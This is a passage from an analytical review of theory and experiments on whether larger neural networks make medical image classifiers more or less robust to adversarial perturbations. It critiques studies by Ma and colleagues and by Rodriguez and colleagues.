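This Lip is the constant over the whole input space, with the distance between images measured as ordinary straight-line (L2) distance.

The proof uses a counting argument in which the training images have random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, any fixed smooth function outputs either +1 or −1 on a share of images no larger than about exp(−d/Lip²), so the chance that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/Lip²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions, so p must be about nd/Lip² or more for at least one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting. Rearranging gives the bound, which holds for any training method because the argument covers every function the network can represent.

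Suppose a hospital has 5,000 colour images of 224 × 224 pixels. Ignoring constants, √(nd/p) is about 5.6 for ResNet-50, which has 23.6 million parameters, and about 26 for CBR-Tiny, which has 1.1 million. A network would need about 750 million parameters for this value to fall to 1.

Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with earlier experiments on 60,000 handwritten digits, a comparison they stress is speculative. In those experiments, the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. The law would suggest between 1 and 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, they estimate 10 to 100 billion, at least ten times more than the robustly trained networks of the time had.

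### Why size is necessary but not sufficient

Under these assumptions, a network must be large to fit noisy labels smoothly, but being large doesn't guarantee that it will be smooth. The bound is only a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, and a network's actual constant can be far higher. For example, if CBR-Tiny had a constant of 30 and ResNet-50 had one of 300, both would satisfy the bound, and the smaller network would be ten times smoother.

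Extra parameters also can't help if the network doesn't use them. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, made this precise for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. The output of such a network bends only at certain boundaries and is linear between them. The bound depends on the number of distinct boundaries, so adding redundant units doesn't change it. Shmalo also removed the limit on the size of the weights, for images drawn uniformly from a sphere or from a Gaussian distribution. That can't be done in general for deeper networks, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law.

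Bubeck and Sellke point out that a network need not fit the noise in its training data. A developer could stop training once the error reaches the noise level, and the theorem would then not require a minimum size. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) examines early stopping in very wide networks whose weights barely move during training (NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, the mathematical tool for analysing them). If training stops early, their error under attack shrinks with more data at the best rate any method can achieve, but if they fit the training data exactly with the smallest possible weights, that error grows without limit. The proof assumes infinite width and a fixed input dimension, so it does not show how a network of 1 million parameters compares with one of 24 million.

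The law also applies to distillation, which means training a large network and compressing it into a small one. Bubeck and Sellke show that distillation improves the small network's bound by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the original.

Von Berg and colleagues extended the law from smooth scores to classifiers. They measure robustness as the average distance from an image to the nearest input with a different prediction, which doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. If every classifier in the family has at least some minimum error rate on new data, then any classifier with a lower error rate than this on the training set has an average distance of at most about √(p/(nd)), ignoring constants and a term that shrinks as d grows. This bound is the reciprocal of the one for smooth scores, so robustness again requires about nd parameters.

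Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks of 128 to 2,048 units per layer on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, until the networks classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. Wider networks were more stable, with a larger average distance, although the gains levelled off. Convolutional networks showed the same pattern. These results come from standard training, which makes them more relevant to ordinary medical networks than the digit experiments above. But the fully connected networks classified only about 50% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so they do not represent a good diagnostic model well. Von Berg and colleagues leave open whether size is ever enough to make a network robust. They cite a 2023 result by Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, who proved that it is enough for one type of very wide network but not for another,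 the random features model.

### Results in which size hurts

In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) studied the second type, the random features model. This is a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting weights, so training changes only the N weights of the output layer. The inputs are Gaussian, and the correct output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The model learns by adversarial training against L2 attacks of size ε. Hassani and Javanmard derived an exact formula for its error under attack in the limit where N, n and d grow in proportion.

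Without an attack, the error is lowest when N is infinitely large. With three training examples per input dimension, no label noise and attack strengths of up to 0.5, the error under attack is lowest when N is finite and somewhat larger than n, and it increases as N grows further. With a weak attack of 0.1 and at least 100 examples per dimension, the error under attack can increase over the whole range of N, in which case the smallest model has the lowest error.

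For attacks of size 1 or more, the error first rises with N and then falls, but it always stays above the error of a model that outputs zero for every input. These attacks are very strong. The correct outputs have a standard deviation of 1 before noise, and an attack of size 1 can change the output of the true rule by 1, so even a model that had learned the true rule exactly would do no better than one that always outputs zero. The results for weak attacks are more relevant to medical imaging, because adversarial perturbations to a scan are meant to leave the diagnosis unchanged.

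These findings don't contradict the law of robustness, which applies only to models that fit the noise. Hassani and Javanmard explain that a small model that doesn't fit its training data perfectly can still have a small Lipschitz constant, and that robustness may require giving up a perfect fit.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, separated clean accuracy from perturbation stability, the share of images for which the network gives the same answer, right or wrong, under every allowed perturbation. Widening a network can improve clean accuracy but reduce stability, so robust accuracy depends on which effect is larger. In their adversarial training experiments, wider networks were less stable at the same training settings but often had higher robust accuracy because their clean accuracy was much better.

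To explain the loss of stability, Wu and colleagues proved an upper bound for fully connected ReLU networks with H layers of width m. If the weights stay very close to their random starting values, the gradient of the loss has a length of at most about √(mH). The bound therefore allows wider networks to have steeper gradients, but doesn't prove that they do. As networks grow, Bubeck and Sellke's lower bound falls and this upper bound rises, so the range of possible steepness widens.

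The conditions are also very strict. The attack must be smaller than a small constant divided by H⁶(log m)³, which is about 3.8 million for a network with five layers (H) of 512 units (m). Changing every pixel of a mid-grey image by 1/255 is a relative change of about 0.008, which is about 30,000 times too large even if the constant is 1. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, wider networks did have larger local Lipschitz constants, but the theorem can't explain this at realistic attack sizes.

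A similar split appears in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025), which separates attacks that leave the true label unchanged from those that move an input across the true boundary between classes. With more parameters per training example, the error under all attacks rises. If only label-preserving attacks count, total error falls because the model makes fewer mistakes on unattacked inputs, but the part caused by the attack still rises. The same pattern held when a neural network replaced the linear classifier on the same synthetic data. Whether size appears to help or hurt therefore depends on whether the error measure includes mistakes on unattacked inputs.

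### Width, depth and starting weights

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, tried to reconcile the opposing results by deriving one bound for narrow and wide networks together. They also studied fully connected ReLU networks whose weights stay near their starting values, a situation known as lazy training. For D layers, width m, input dimension d and o outputs, with a common random start called He initialisation, the average change in output per unit of perturbation is at most about

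√(D³m/d) · exp(−m/D³) + √(o/d)

As the width m grows from a small value, the square root makes the first term larger. Once m is well above D³, the exponential dominates and the bound approaches a constant. The turning point is m = D³/2. Taken literally, this formula gives a width of about 63 for a five-layer network, which a CBR network exceeds within its first few layers. For a 50-layer network it gives 62,500, far above the 2,048 channels in ResNet-50's final stage. The comparison is only suggestive, because the theorem doesn't cover convolutions or the shortcut connections of residual networks.

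The effect of depth depends on the starting weights. Under He initialisation, the bound gets worse with depth. Under LeCun initialisation, which uses smaller random weights, the bound shrinks by a factor of about 1.4 with each extra layer, so ten layers give a bound roughly 16 times lower than two, ignoring the width term. The signal also shrinks, which makes deep networks of this kind hard to train. Zhu and colleagues found the predicted patterns in networks of 2 to 10 layers trained on handwritten digits. For two-layer networks whose weights change a lot during training, they proved that width helps early in training, but only if it is much greater than the square of the number of training images, which means well above 25 million for 5,000 images.

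The larger problem for medical use is that Zhu and colleagues average over random perturbations, and a network can be very stable on average but still easy to attack. In the linear example, a random perturbation shifted the score by about 0.015, while an attack of the same size shifted it by 5.9.

Bubeck and Sellke's version for deep networks suggests the opposite about depth, since the minimum Lipschitz constant becomes √(nd/(Dp)), which falls as layers are added. They caution against reading much into this, because the dependence on depth almost disappears if the product of the layers' largest amplification factors stays moderate. Developers usually want that product to be moderate to keep training stable.

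### Do the assumptions fit fine-tuned medical networks?

Small training sets are the most obvious problem. For images from a single distribution and a 95% probability that the result holds, Bubeck and Sellke's formal theorem requires n·η² to be at least about 50,750. Labels between −1 and 1 can't have a noise variance above 1, so η can't exceed 1, and the theorem never applies to a set of 5,000 images. A training set as large as Raghu and colleagues' set of 250,000 fundus photographs could meet the condition, but only if η were at least 0.45. With two classes and evenly spread noise, even the best possible classifier would then have to get the label wrong for about 13% of images. Graders might disagree that often on some tasks, but hardly on all.

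The expression √(nd/p) also leaves out constant factors. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives a version of the bound with every constant written out, and it is smaller than √(nd/p) by a factor of at least 512 when c = 1. This reduces the figure of 26 for CBR-Tiny to about 0.05 or less, which any useful classifier would exceed anyway. That version also requires more than 11,000 images at any level of confidence. The figures of 5.6 and 26 are therefore best read as showing that the minimum Lipschitz constant varies inversely with the square root of the parameter count, not as estimates of either network's Lipschitz constant.

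The number of pixels probably overstates the dimension too. Neighbouring pixels are similar and all retinas look broadly alike, so medical images vary in far fewer than 150,528 ways. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 effective dimensions for ImageNet, and hope that the law holds with the effective dimension in place of d. They warn that the right figure may be higher if the images are tightly clustered. The table gives √(nd/p), without constants, for both values of d. Its last row is for a ResNet-50 with frozen ImageNet weights, where training changes only the new 262,000-weight layer described earlier.

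| Network | Weights trained on medical labels | 5,000 images, d = 150,528 | 5,000 images, d = 40 | 250,000 images, d = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 million | 26 | 0.43 | 3.0 |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 million | 9.4 | 0.15 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 million | 5.6 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50, new layer only | 0.26 million | 54 | 0.87 | 6.2 |

A classifier that outputs +1 and −1 for images about one unit apart needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 2, so the law's lower bound adds nothing when it is below 1. With 40 effective dimensions and 5,000 images, even CBR-Tiny has more parameters than the law requires. The law then gives a reason to use a larger network only when there are more noisy labels to memorise. A hospital with a small data set therefore has less reason to choose a large network on these grounds than one with hundreds of thousands of images.

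The last row matters for pretrained models. Only the parameters that the developer fits to the noisy medical labels count in the theorem, because the frozen weights were fixed before those labels were used. By this count, a frozen ResNet-50 is smaller than CBR-Tiny, and the frozen 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 model mentioned earlier could be smaller still. Weights that move only slightly still count, but in the full formula p is multiplied by the logarithm of a quantity that grows with the region in which the weights can move. Shrinking this region a millionfold might cut the logarithm from about 20 to 6, which has the same effect as removing two thirds of the parameters. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate therefore makes a network count as somewhat smaller, but freezing its layers has a much larger effect.

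Staying near the starting point also resembles the lazy training that Wu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues assume. Raghu and colleagues found that ResNet-50's lowest layers change little when trained on medical images. But the proofs use the statistics of random starting weights, and ImageNet weights have structure that random ones lack. Hassani and Javanmard's model is like a frozen network with a new output layer, except that its frozen features are also random and it learns by adversarial training. Even if their results carried over, they wouldn't clearly favour CBR-Tiny. With 5,000 images, CBR-Tiny has 220 parameters per image and ResNet-50 has about 4,700, so both have far more parameters per image than the small models that did best in Hassani and Javanmard's theory.

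Isoperimetry is the hardest assumption to check. Images from several cameras or hospitals may form a mixture, which Bubeck and Sellke allow, but the number of images needed then grows slightly faster than the number of components. When von Berg and colleagues made synthetic data less concentrated, the link between width and stability weakened. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bound for arbitrary data is of order n^(1/d), and that it keeps this form when the analysis is extended to error under attack across all functions of a given smoothness. For 5,000 images, n^(1/d) is about 1.00006 at full image dimension and 1.24 at 40 dimensions. Without isoperimetry, the bound therefore constrains very little and no longer depends on p.

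Other features of medical tasks fit the theory better. Many tasks have only two classes, as von Berg and colleagues' theorem assumes, while Shmalo's bound weakens in proportion to the number of outputs. Training length varies between studies. Ma and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data, which could be enough to memorise noisy labels, while Ke and colleagues stopped after three. The law may apply only to networks trained long enough to memorise such labels, whatever their size.

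The law also uses L2 distance, whereas the medical studies mostly use L∞ attacks. Bubeck and Sellke's minimum still holds for L∞, because the sum of a gradient's absolute entries is never less than its L2 length. But the sum can be up to 388 times that length at this image size, so two networks with the same L2 constant may differ greatly in how easily an L∞ attack fools them. Bubeck and Sellke believe a version of the law designed for L∞ is true but haven't proved it.

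The theoretical case against large networks could be stronger in medicine than elsewhere because small and large networks can have similar clean accuracy. On everyday photographs, wider networks can make up for lower stability by making fewer mistakes on clean images. On fundus photographs, ResNet-50 and the smaller CBR-LargeT are within half a point of AUC of each other, so the larger network has almost no accuracy gain to offset a loss of stability. If larger medical networks are less stable, their robust accuracy should be lower too.

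## The claim that overparameterised networks make medical models easier to attack

Ma and colleagues argued in a 2019 preprint, later published in *Pattern Recognition*, that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs, mainly because developers use networks too complex for the task. Very small perturbations fooled every medical classifier they trained. However, they did not compare medical images with everyday photographs under equivalent conditions, and they never varied the size of the network.

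### Attacks on three medical tasks

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 separately for three two-class tasks. The first was to detect referable retinopathy, with 75,397 fundus photographs for training. The second was to distinguish chest X-rays with pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) from those with no finding, with 53,219 training images. The third was to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions in 18,438 dermoscopy images (magnified photographs of the skin).

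They then ran untargeted attacks with full access to the weights. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used the basic iterative method (BIM), which resembles PGD but has no random start, and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which optimises the gap between logits instead of the cross-entropy. The table gives accuracy at ε = 1/255.

| Attack | Fundus photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
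| None | 91.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| FGSM | 1.2% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| BIM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| CW | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The skin test set had only 533 images, and the 0.4% remaining after the PGD attack matches two of the 467 images the network had classified correctly before it.

Ma and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on X-rays with a third class (mass) and a fourth (nodule). At ε = 1/255, PGD left 0.0% accuracy whatever the number of classes. Differences appeared at ε = 0.3/255:

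| Classes | No attack | FGSM | BIM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.0% | 16.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 90.0% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 84.3% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

They conclude that classifiers with more classes are even more vulnerable. Most of the table fits that conclusion, but clean accuracy also fell by almost 10 points as they added classes, so the four-class network probably had smaller margins before any attack.

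### A weak X-ray classifier

The two-class X-ray network was a poor classifier despite its 94.0% accuracy. Its AUC on unaltered images was 61.3, where random guessing would score 50. The fundus and skin networks scored 81.9 and 78.7.

Ma and colleagues may have computed AUC on the skin images from the network's yes-or-no answers rather than its probabilities, since all five published pairs of accuracy and AUC would then match whole numbers of images. AUC computed this way is the average of the share of diseased images the network catches and the share of healthy images it clears. If they scored the X-rays the same way, and most of the X-rays were healthy, the network caught only 22% to 29% of the patients with pneumothorax.

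No hospital would want that network, so its collapse under attack is weak evidence about good X-ray classifiers. Nearly all the images it classified correctly before the attack were healthy. Its fragility may also have a cause other than size. A network trained for 300 passes on a task it can't do well may memorise its few positive cases, and the law of robustness links memorising to steep changes in output.

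### The comparison with everyday photographs

To show that medical images are easier to attack, Ma and colleagues compare their 1/255 with a figure for everyday photographs. They write that attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet often need more than 8/255 to succeed, and cite a graph from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). The graph covers one ImageNet network, Inception-v3, and differs from the medical tests in several ways.

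The most effective attack in the graph was targeted, pushing each image towards the class that the network considered least likely, such as an aeroplane for a photograph of a dog. The attacks of Ma and colleagues were untargeted. Kurakin and colleagues also used few steps, the number being the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε in brightness levels. Each step changed a pixel by one brightness level. At ε = 2/255, their formula gives two or three steps, compared with 20 in the medical PGD attacks.

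The smallest ε that Kurakin and colleagues tried was 2/255, so their results can't show what happens at 1/255. Even at 2/255, the targeted attack cut accuracy on 102 randomly chosen photographs from 75.5% to 20.6%, and at 8/255 it cut accuracy to 0.0%. Their untargeted iterative attack cut accuracy to 28.4% at 2/255 and 26.5% at 8/255 (on separate random samples). Because quadrupling ε made so little difference to the untargeted attack, that attack is a poor measure of a network's robustness.

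Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) give a fairer figure in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*. They attacked an undefended ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with 20-step untargeted PGD. The network's clean accuracy on their test photographs was 93.0%, close to the X-ray network's 94.0%. They report the share of images misclassified, which the table converts to accuracy.

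| ε | ImageNet, PGD | X-rays, PGD | ImageNet, FGSM | X-rays, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1/255 | 64.2% | not given | 72.5% | not given |
| 0.3/255 | 13.7% | 0.6% | 36.9% | 16.3% |
| 0.5/255 | 2.1% | not given | 22.4% | not given |
| 1/255 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 1.9% |

At 1/255, PGD fools the ImageNet network on 99.5% of photographs, so the eightfold difference in ε disappears. FGSM even leaves the skin network more accurate than the ImageNet network, at 30.0% compared with 10.6%.

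A smaller gap remains at 0.3/255, where the ImageNet network still classifies about one photograph in seven correctly and the X-ray network classifies almost no images correctly. Ma and colleagues don't specify whether they measured ε on their −1 to 1 intensity scale. If they did, the gap would be wider, because 0.3/255 would be only 0.15 of a brightness step. The gap is also surprising because they found that more classes make a network easier to attack, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes while the X-ray task has two. But they tabulate results at 0.3/255 only for X-rays, where their two-class network was at its weakest. The results therefore support the conclusion that this X-ray network was more fragile than an ImageNet network, but not that medical networks in general are.

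### Two explanations

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the fragility they found, one of which concerns the images. They drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would alter the loss most, and found that some medical images had much larger sensitive regions than everyday photographs. They suggest that rich biological texture makes the network respond to areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which an attacker can then exploit. They call this only a partial answer, since everyday photographs can have complex textures too. A saliency map also depends on the network, so large sensitive regions may be a symptom of the network's fragility rather than a cause.

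Ma and colleagues consider overparameterisation the more important explanation. Their first piece of evidence is a set of pictures made by averaging the output of one intermediate layer of ResNet-50 over all its channels. Medical images produced simple patterns, whereas everyday photographs produced complex shapes. They infer that the medical tasks need only simple features and therefore don't require a complex network.

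This is suggestive at best, because the layer has 512 channels and averaging them into one picture discards most of what the network computes. The layer is also only about a quarter of the way through the network. Raghu and colleagues found that ResNet-50's lowest layers change little when it learns a medical task, so the filters up to this point may still be close to those from ImageNet. A fundus photograph is a fairly uniform disc with thin vessels, so those filters might produce a plain picture from it however hard the diagnosis is.

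The second piece of evidence is a set of loss surfaces. For a given image x, Ma and colleagues computed two directions. The first, g, is the sign of the loss gradient in the network under attack, which is the direction FGSM uses. The second, h, comes from separately trained surrogate networks. They then moved the image along both at once,

x′ = x + ε₁·g + ε₂·h

and increased ε₁ and ε₂ from 0 to 8/255. Plotting the loss at each combination gives a surface whose height shows how badly the network does on the altered image. The surfaces around medical images rose extremely sharply, while those around everyday photographs looked flat. Ma and colleagues reason that a network too complex for a simple task learns a sharp loss surface, and that on such a surface a small perturbation is enough to cause a mistake.

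### What a sharp loss surface can show

The steepness of the loss surface alone is a poor guide to how easily an attack succeeds, because steepness depends on the scale of the logits. In a network with two classes, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin. If an attack moves the margin from 4 to −4, the loss rises from about 0.02 to 4.02. If every logit is ten times larger, the same attack moves the margin from 40 to −40, and the loss rises from almost 0 to 40. The second surface looks ten times as steep, but the prediction changes at the same point. The medical networks were trained for 300 passes through the data, which gave their logits plenty of time to grow.

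The flat surfaces are equally hard to interpret. They extend to 8/255, but Benz and colleagues found that a single FGSM step of 3/255 made ResNet-50 misclassify 93.9% of photographs. A surface can therefore look flat on a plot even when the network is very easy to attack. The ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant would give a better comparison.

Even if sharpness were measured reliably, these experiments wouldn't link it to network size. Ma and colleagues used ResNet-50 for every medical task, so the parameter count hardly changed. They argue that the same network is more overparameterised on an easier task. But the medical and everyday tasks also differed in their images, number of classes, number of training examples and training procedure, and any of these could affect the loss surface. To isolate the effect of size, they would have needed to train smaller networks on the same medical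 images to similar clean accuracy and repeat the attacks.

Ma and colleagues sometimes word the claim more strongly than this evidence allows. At one point they say they will show that the vulnerability is "largely caused" by overparameterised networks, but when they summarise the same results, they say only that overparameterisation may contribute to it.

### The source cited for the link

Ma and colleagues claim that an over-complex network on a simple task usually causes a sharp loss, and cite *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which established adversarial training with PGD. Mądry and colleagues make no such claim in that paper. They compare how far the loss rises under attack across training methods, and find that it rises much less in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. On size, they come close to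 the opposite view. Their larger networks withstood one-step attacks better even under standard training, and they argue that a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary between classes, and so more capacity.

*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) takes a view closer to that of Ma and colleagues. It disputes the advice to increase capacity and calls unneeded capacity a liability for robustness. It argues in part that the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues leave much of their capacity unused. Mądry and colleagues had themselves reported that their network for handwritten digits used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer. This is good evidence that the layer was larger than it needed to be, but it doesn't show that the excess did any harm, because filters that a network ignores can't make its output easier to change.

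### Attackers without access to the weights

Bortsova and colleagues object to the claim on different grounds. They agree that small perturbations fool medical networks when the attacker has the weights, but in their transfer tests the perturbations became visible before the attacks were highly effective. They conclude that medical systems may not be very easy to attack without the weights. On fundus photographs, for instance, a PGD transfer attack of about 1.3/255 lowered the AUC from 86 to 72, whereas Ma and colleagues, who had full access to the network, needed only 1/255 to reduce accuracy to zero.

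Bortsova and colleagues report that the visibility of a perturbation depends on the type of image. A change of about 2.6/255 was almost imperceptible on fundus photographs but faintly visible on X-rays. Comparing two kinds of image at the same ε can therefore be unfair, because an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed can change one kind more than the other. They judged visibility mainly by eye, on a subset of images, and suggest that a blinded study with medical experts would be better.

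The objection is weaker for the kind of network that Ma and colleagues studied. Bortsova and colleagues used randomly initialised networks to test how an attack's visibility and success change with ε. They also found that fundus and X-ray attacks transfer much better between networks that both start from ImageNet weights. Finlayson and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet networks, and their transfer attacks on fundus photographs were also very successful. The objection also doesn't bear on size, because transfer also depends on the surrogate.

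Ma and colleagues also found that attacks on medical images were easy to detect. Simple detectors that used the network's internal features reached an AUC above 98% against every attack the team tried. The team did not test attacks designed to evade the detectors, and Bortsova and colleagues warn that attackers who take a detector into account can often get around it.

### How later work used the claim

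*Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wasserman, 2022) repeats both the finding that medical networks are more vulnerable and the explanation that overparameterisation is responsible. It also repeats the mistaken citation, crediting Mądry and colleagues with attributing sharp loss surfaces to overparameterisation.

Wasserman's own results fit the claim poorly. He fine-tuned ResNet-50 from ImageNet weights for the same three kinds of task and attacked it with PGD. The skin network's accuracy fell to 0% at an ε of 0.01, or about 2.6/255 if intensities ran from 0 to 1. On fundus photographs, the same ε reduced accuracy by only about 3%. The X-ray network still classified 80.5% of images correctly at an ε of 0.32, or about 82/255 on the same assumption.

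The X-ray result is suspiciously good, because an attacker allowed to change pixels that much could turn every mid-tone pixel the same grey. Wasserman also trained Inception-ResNet-v2 on the X-rays, and it was usable only up to an ε of 0.005. He used only one attack, PGD, so gradient masking could explain the difference between the networks, as could different intensity scales. Inception-ResNet-v2 has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-50, but given these doubts and the very different architectures, the comparison can't show whether size affects robustness.

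Wasserman set out to test the effect of adding an attention block to ResNet-50, and this result is more useful. The block, which learns to give more weight to some parts of the image, increased the parameter count by less than 1.3%. On skin lesions, clean accuracy fell from 90.5% to 88.0%. At an ε of 0.01, however, the network with attention did better than chance, while the one without it got every image wrong. If masking doesn't explain that difference, robustness can change a great deal with almost no change in size.

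Evidence from everyday photographs also gives the claim little support. Bortsova and colleagues cite Su and colleagues' 2018 comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers, in which deeper networks were slightly more robust than shallower ones of the same family. Those networks had to sort images into 1,000 classes, though, so they may have had less spare capacity than a ResNet-50 that only has to recognise retinopathy. Rodriguez and colleagues tested the claim more directly by training networks of different sizes on the same medical images.

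## A direct test of small against large networks on three medical tasks

Unlike Ma and colleagues, Rodriguez and colleagues compared different networks. They trained five on the same medical images and attacked them all the same way. CBR-LargeT, a plain five-layer network, was far more robust than the four residual networks of 8 to 50 layers, which the team attributes to its lower complexity. However, CBR-LargeT probably didn't have the fewest parameters of the five, and it differed from the others in more than depth.

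### Networks, images and attacks

The team used three public datasets. One has 5,863 chest X-rays, labelled pneumonia or normal. Another has about 17,800 dermoscopy images, labelled melanoma or not. The largest has 84,495 OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina) in four classes: abnormal blood vessel growth, deposits called drusen, diabetic swelling, and normal.

A residual network, or ResNet, consists of blocks with shortcut connections that add each block's input to its output. The team varied complexity by removing blocks, which gave ResNets of 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers. Each network started from random weights, and the team kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. They trained each network on ten random splits of each dataset.

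They then attacked about 150 test images from each class with full access to the weights, so about 300 images per run for the two-class tasks and 600 for OCT. FGSM and PGD both pushed each image towards the class that the network considered least likely, and PGD took 20 steps of ε/10. (The printed PGD formula has a plus sign, which would push images away from that class. This is presumably a misprint, since the attack reduced one network's accuracy to 0.4%.)

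### Results under standard training

The table gives average accuracy in per cent with the standard deviation over the ten runs.

| Task and attack | CBR-LargeT | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, none | 96.4 ± 1.8 | 97.4 ± 1.0 | 97.5 ± 1.2 | 97.4 ± 1.0 | 96.9 ± 1.3 |
| X-ray, FGSM, ε = 1 | 88.8 ± 2.1 | 24.6 ± 11.1 | 15.1 ± 10.7 | 5.8 ± 3.3 | 9.4 ± 5.8 |
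| X-ray, PGD, ε = 1 | 88.4 ± 2.3 | 15.1 ± 10.0 | 7.1 ± 9.3 | 0.4 ± 0.6 | 0.8 ± 1.2 |
| Dermoscopy, none | 96.4 ± 1.0 | 95.5 ± 1.0 | 95.0 ± 1.2 | 95.1 ± 1.5 | 95.2 ± 0.9 |
| Dermoscopy, FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 92.8 ± 1.5 | 66.3 ± 12.4 | 49.4 ± 5.7 | 53.2 ± 13.1 | 49.1 ± 7.3 |
| Dermoscopy, PGD, ε = 0.1 | 92.6 ± 1.7 | 53.3 ± 10.6 | 38.2 ± 7.7 | 41.8 ± 15.8 | 43.6 ± 14.9 |
| OCT, none | 96.3 ± 0.7 | 95.5 ± 1.1 | 95.0 ± 0.8 | 95.1 ± 1.1 | 95.2 ± 2.7 |
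| OCT, FGSM, ε = 2 | 88.6 ± 2.1 | 63.9 ± 6.6 | 63.0 ± 3.9 | 67.9 ± 3.9 | 68.7 ± 5.4 |
| OCT, PGD, ε = 2 | 78.4 ± 10.7 | 55.9 ± 8.6 | 35.2 ± 9.3 | 38.0 ± 8.2 | 36.1 ± 11.6 |

Under PGD, CBR-LargeT beat the next-best network by 73 points on X-rays, 39 on dermoscopy and 22 on OCT. The team chose each ε to show the widest gap, so these leads are close to the largest in the study. But they are much too large to come from chance variation between runs.

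The ResNets are a fairer comparison, because they share a design. ResNet-8 beat ResNet-50 under PGD by 14 points on X-rays, 10 on dermoscopy and 20 on OCT. The standard errors of these differences are about 3, 6 and 5 points, so the dermoscopy result is weak. (The true uncertainty is larger, since the ten splits reuse many of the same images.)

Rodriguez and colleagues describe an inverse relationship between complexity and robustness on all three datasets, but it mostly disappears beyond 20 layers. On dermoscopy, accuracy under PGD rises slightly from ResNet-20 to ResNet-50, and on OCT the three deeper networks are within 3 points of each other. Under FGSM on OCT, ResNet-50 is the most robust of the four ResNets and beats ResNet-8 by almost 5 points. The data support a large advantage for CBR-LargeT and a smaller one for ResNet-8, but no steady decline in robustness with depth. In 2018,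 Paschali and colleagues had compared less closely matched networks and concluded that depth seems to make classifiers more resistant.

The clean accuracies appear to contain an error. Each of the four ResNets has the same average on dermoscopy as on OCT, to two decimal places, although the standard deviations differ. Four such matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so someone probably copied one set of averages into the wrong rows. The exact clean accuracy of the ResNets on one of the two tasks is therefore unknown. The error may not affect the conclusion, because the team also plots the results and describes clean accuracy as similar on every dataset.

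### The units of epsilon

The paper doesn't state the units of ε for these attacks, but the values in the table are almost certainly in units of 1/255. The team scaled pixel intensities to run from 0 to 1. If ε = 1 were on that scale, an attacker could replace any X-ray with any other image, and no classifier could keep 88% accuracy. The team also writes ε as 3/255, 1/255 and 10/255 in the section on adversarial training.

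On that reading, the dermoscopy attack changes each pixel by at most a tenth of a brightness step. An ordinary 8-bit image file can't store a change that small, so an attacker would have to alter the values after the software has loaded the image. The X-ray attack changes each pixel by up to one full step, which a file could store.

The ε value for dermoscopy is also uncertain by a factor of two. Rodriguez's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Toward Security and Privacy Enhanced Deep Neural Networks*, gives the same dermoscopy accuracies at ε = 0.2. A few of its PGD results for X-rays and OCT also differ, by up to 0.6 points. None of these discrepancies changes which network ranks first.

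### Which network was the smallest?

Rodriguez and colleagues call CBR-LargeT the least complex network in the study. It has the fewest layers, but it also has about 8.5 million parameters. The paper gives no parameter counts for the ResNets, and their layer numbers would fit two designs.

One possibility is the small ResNet designed for CIFAR-10 photographs. It has three groups of n blocks with two layers each, plus a first and a last layer, for 6n + 2 layers in total. Setting n to 1, 3, 5 and 8 gives 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers. In the usual version, with 16 to 64 filters per layer, the 8-layer network has under 0.1 million parameters, and the others have about 0.27, 0.46 and 0.75 million. If the team used these networks, the most robust network, CBR-LargeT, also had the most parameters, over ten times as many as the largest ResNet.

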